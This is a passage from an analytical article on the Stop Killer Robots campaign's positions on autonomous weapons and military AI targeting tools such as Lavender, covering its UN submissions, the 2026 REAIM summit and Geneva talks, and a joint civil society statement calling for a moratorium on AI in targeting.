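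The campaign had answered much of this before the paper appeared. When the United States announced a political declaration on military AI in 2023, the campaign objected in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* that it offered no new international rules. Stop Killer Robots answers the claim that autonomous weapons would be more precise and save lives by saying that people made similar claims about landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. This comparison is not very strong. It shows that advocates of a weapon can be wrong about its benefits, but a mine explodes under anyone who steps on it, so it is little evidence of how well a modern sensor can identify a tank.

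The campaign's better argument is that commanders must judge whether an attack is necessary and proportionate, and that a machine does not understand the context in which it attacks. Existing law already requires those judgments, and the treaty would add rules meant to ensure that a person knows enough to make them. The treaty would probably permit the weapons for which the American claim about protecting civilians is most plausible, such as a missile that recognises tanks in a limited area.

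The two sides disagree most about weapons that target people. In a 2024 submission, the United States wrote that the most important issue was whether the people who use these weapons "can rely on" them to select and engage targets. On that view, a sufficiently reliable sentry gun would be acceptable. The campaign would oppose even a reliable one, because it objects to automated killing itself.

Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at SIPRI, argued in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that a "ban or bust" mentality on both sides had reduced the debate to whether to negotiate a binding treaty. The article drew on *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), which found that policymakers were weighing many more options, including how restrictive the rules should be and whether they should cover human rights and security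 as well as humanitarian harm. Some wanted comprehensive change at once because they feared that a modest agreement would prevent a better one. Others thought that a political declaration or guidance on existing law would still influence behaviour and could lead to a treaty later.

"Ban or bust" would be an unfair description of what the campaign wants to prohibit. Its proposal would leave many autonomous weapons legal, and it was willing to start negotiations from a text that did not include its proposed prohibition on targeting people. The criticism fits the campaign's position on legal form much better, since the campaign told states in August that only a move to binding negotiations was acceptable. Blanchard concedes that a more nuanced debate might make agreement harder, because states would have more to disagree about. The campaign can also point to the record of the gradual approach,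 under which states agreed on non-binding guiding principles in 2019 but seven years later have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

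## What the campaign says about other military uses of AI

An army can use AI to choose whom to attack without owning an autonomous weapon. Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems and the American Project Maven analyse data such as satellite images, drone footage and telecommunications, and recommend targets to people. Stop Killer Robots does not count these systems as weapons because they only make recommendations, and the treaty it wants would not cover them. The campaign finds this distinction useful for lobbying, but it objects to how armies use such systems and wants separate rules for them.

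### Objections to target-recommendation software

People often trust a computer's recommendation more than they should, a tendency called automation bias. The campaign worries that officers will rely on the targets software recommends without understanding how it chose them. Human Rights Watch explains that this could mislead even a conscientious officer. The software may use incomplete or wrong data to infer that someone is probably a fighter, and the officer cannot see the flaws on the screen. The officer then applies the laws of war to information they cannot check.

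Rapid review makes the problem worse. Human Rights Watch cites an investigation by +972 Magazine, which reported that Lavender had flagged tens of thousands of people as suspected members of Palestinian armed groups. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike. In many cases they confirmed only that the target was male, although they knew the system sometimes made errors.

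The campaign calls this "nominal" approval, because the person who authorises the strike contributes almost nothing to the decision. It also warns of an accountability "smoke screen". After an unlawful strike, for example, the officer could blame the software, and the manufacturer could reply that the officer approved the target.

Armies adopt these systems largely for their speed. In 2025 British forces tested a targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia, and its backers said it could cut the time to find and strike a target from hours or days to minutes. International humanitarian law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses to work faster cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse.

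Most of these objections are about how people use the software. An officer who had an hour for each name and could see the underlying evidence would avoid many of the problems reported with Lavender. But the campaign's objection to digital dehumanisation would remain, because the software would still reduce a person to data. If that alone makes such software unacceptable, no safeguard can fix it. The campaign has not been entirely consistent on this point.

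### The submission of April 2025

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to gather views on military AI and write a report, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots replied in April 2025 with its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, arguing that a treaty on autonomous weapons "alone may not be enough" and that states must also prevent grave harm from other uses of new technology.

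The campaign gave two reasons for considering these subjects together. An army could create an autonomous weapon by connecting software that recommends targets to an armed platform that strikes whatever the software lists. And even if a person nominally approves each target, the campaign wrote, the strikes "do not sit far from" those of an autonomous weapon. It therefore expected that states would need to adapt many of the rules they had developed for autonomous weapons to other tools.

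The submission also covered harms that have little to do with any particular weapon. The campaign warned that faster warfare could lead to unwanted escalation and an arms race. It also argued that AI systems inevitably reproduce society's racism, sexism and ableism, so using them to process people in war would hurt marginalised groups most.

The campaign asked states for strong regulation of AI in the use of force, "with unacceptable uses prevented", and gave Israel's reported use of decision-support systems in Gaza as its main example. It also wanted states to consider "other legal instruments" to preserve human control and protect dignity. It did not draft one or specify which uses would be acceptable, but its request for regulation makes sense only if some uses would remain.

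### The REAIM summit and the Geneva exchanges

So far, governments have mostly dealt with military AI through voluntary principles. In February 2026 they met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first two summits had produced a non-binding "Call to Action" and a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", and the campaign expected another non-binding outcome. Stop Killer Robots (2026) called for "laws – not guidelines" in a press release.

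In the release, Elizabeth Minor, the campaign's head of policy, called it unacceptable for any weapon or tool to reduce someone to "a data point for killing". Taken literally, that would rule out all software that suggests people as targets, however carefully officers reviewed its output.

In a June briefing for UN talks on military AI, Human Rights Watch joined the campaign in calling for an immediate moratorium, or temporary halt, on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". They also wanted states to disclose how they use AI when they use force.

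States could lift the moratorium once they had put certain guarantees in place. Targeting systems would have to use reliable data gathered without violating human rights. People would have to be able to keep up with the systems' speed and scale, and make a deliberate, informed decision whenever lives were at stake. The systems would also have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The moratorium could last for years because engineers still struggle to explain the outputs of many AI systems, but it is not a permanent ban. Human Rights Watch also made its own recommendations, such as common good practices for testing military AI, but these are not necessarily coalition policy.

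The General Assembly arranged the June talks in resolution 80/58, adopted in December 2025. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Russia and the United States voted against it, although several delegations had argued that three days of informal exchanges were a modest request. The meeting opened in Geneva on 15 June with an overview of the Secretary-General's report, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' agenda, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

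In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) describe autonomous weapons as "a narrow subset of the military uses of AI". They explain that the new discussions were meant to complement the older talks on those weapons. Stop Killer Robots gave a statement at the twelfth of the thirteen sessions.

In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, the strictest measure Klare (2026) reports from the meeting was a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, which would not affect most military AI. Participants also discussed milder options, such as a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions involved in killing people. Russia opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend. Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, but left the next step to the General Assembly. One possibility, according to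 Just Security (2026), is a single UN process to replace the scattered discussions of military AI and autonomous weapons. That might be more efficient, but it would make the two subjects easier to confuse.

### The joint statement on AI in warfare

On the day the exchanges opened, civil society groups published the joint statement that CADE reported under a headline about halting "AI use in military". Access Now's *Sign on form for statement on AI in warfare* (2026) names Access Now, a digital rights organisation, and Amnesty International as the statement's authors. CADE listed the "Stop Killer Robots Campaign" among the signatories, and the original text, Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, confirms that this is the global coalition. It is number 107 of the 137 organisations listed, and its groups in Austria, New Zealand, Finland and Hungary have separate entries.

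The signatories ask states to halt the use of AI tools "in the conduct of military targeting" and to be open about how they use AI in hostilities. They ask companies to stop selling decision-support systems for military kill chains and for targeting people. Unlike the campaign with its moratorium, the signatories state no conditions for ending these demands, although they say that meaningful human control of the technology is impossible "at present".

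Two other demands on companies go well beyond targeting. The signatories want companies to stop selling decision-support AI for military use, even for "non-lethal purposes", until accountability, human control, oversight and transparency are possible. This demand could cover a language model that helps a headquarters compare supply routes. They also want companies to refuse contracts with armed forces "that commit possible violations of international law". This applies to any product, so a company might have to refuse to sell such an army even software for scheduling repairs. "Possible violations" is a low threshold, and many armies at war would meet it.

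The signatories do not ask for a halt to any other AI, but they say a company should not take a contract if it cannot prevent or reduce the risk of contributing to violations of humanitarian or human rights law. A company that met this demanding standard could keep selling to armed forces.

The campaign endorsed all of this by signing, but it did not write the statement, and the moratorium that the campaign itself calls for covers only targeting. The demand about non-lethal decision support is therefore weaker evidence of the campaign's priorities than the moratorium is.

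### Members that go further, and some that are more cautious

The campaign's New Zealand branch wants one treaty to cover both autonomous weapons and military AI. Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand argued in their *Submission to the UN Secretary-General on AI in the Military Domain* (2025) that a new instrument must also cover systems that automate important decisions about the use of force, such as generating targets and deploying forces. The global coalition told the Secretary-General that it wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons "alongside other measures".

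The New Zealand groups also used stronger language, though even they want a mixture of prohibitions and regulations, and they specify that the treaty must cover AI "in combat". They called responsible military AI "surely an oxymoron", and wrote that the central ethical aim is to prevent attacks on people by "any system utilising digital code and/or sensors". Read literally, that would include many guided weapons that a person aims and fires. Someone who read only these passages could reasonably conclude that the campaign opposes military AI altogether.

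The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network, which has more than 200 members, was more cautious at the June exchanges. It acknowledged that AI "might offer operational advantages" and asked for both the treaty on autonomous weapons and legal limits on "the most dangerous applications". The network insisted that no system should select or engage targets without meaningful human involvement.

Not every leading member of the coalition signed the joint statement either. Four of the nine organisations that Stop Killer Robots names as its steering committee signed in their own names: Amnesty International, Article 36, Mines Action Canada and the Latin American network SEHLAC. Human Rights Watch and the Dutch peace organisation PAX are not among the signatories. They may still agree with the statement, and Human Rights Watch supports the moratorium on AI in targeting, but their absence is a reason not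 to attribute every sentence of it to every member.

### What the demands would leave in use

A halt to AI in targeting would not be a ban on all military AI, because armies also use AI to run training, manage supplies and predict when an engine will need repair. The campaign does not ask any state to stop doing these things or to give up robots for bomb disposal or rescue work, though it says that armed forces should use such robots "in line with legal and ethical norms".

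The joint statement complicates this only slightly, because it addresses its demands about non-lethal decision support and lawbreaking armies to companies. If companies complied, some armies would lose a supplier of logistics software, in some cases only temporarily. An army that wrote its own could keep using it without going against anything the signatories ask of states.

Some uses are harder to classify because the same software can do several jobs. A program that labels vehicles in drone footage could help a commander route an aid convoy away from fighting or supply the next target for an air strike. The campaign's moratorium would cover only the second use. Rifle sights that track a target a soldier has already chosen are also hard to classify. AI is arguably not the "basis" for the soldier's decision, so the moratorium might not apply, but the joint statement's broader phrase "in the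 conduct of military targeting" could include them.

### AI that the treaty would not cover

The campaign opposes using AI to select targets, at least until new rules are in place, even in systems that fall outside the proposed treaty. Some people wrongly assume that it does not object to any system outside the treaty. This was easier to believe before 2021, when the campaign's coordinator wrote that the coalition did not oppose the military use of AI technologies, a statement that is now too broad.

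In the campaign's annual report for 2025, executive director Nicole van Rooijen described a "pipeline of harm" that starts with the collection of personal data without informed consent. The data then goes into algorithms that can ultimately target individuals. Stop Killer Robots considers autonomous weapons "merely the endpoint" of this process, and wants people working on civilian and military AI to stop treating the two as separate problems.

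For example, the campaign told the UN Secretary-General that facial recognition had already harmed privacy and freedom of assembly, and that many legal experts considered its use to identify people in a crowd wholly incompatible with human rights law. Van Rooijen said the campaign does not intend to become the expert on every stage of the pipeline, and that it hopes the wider work will put more pressure on governments to agree to the weapons treaty.
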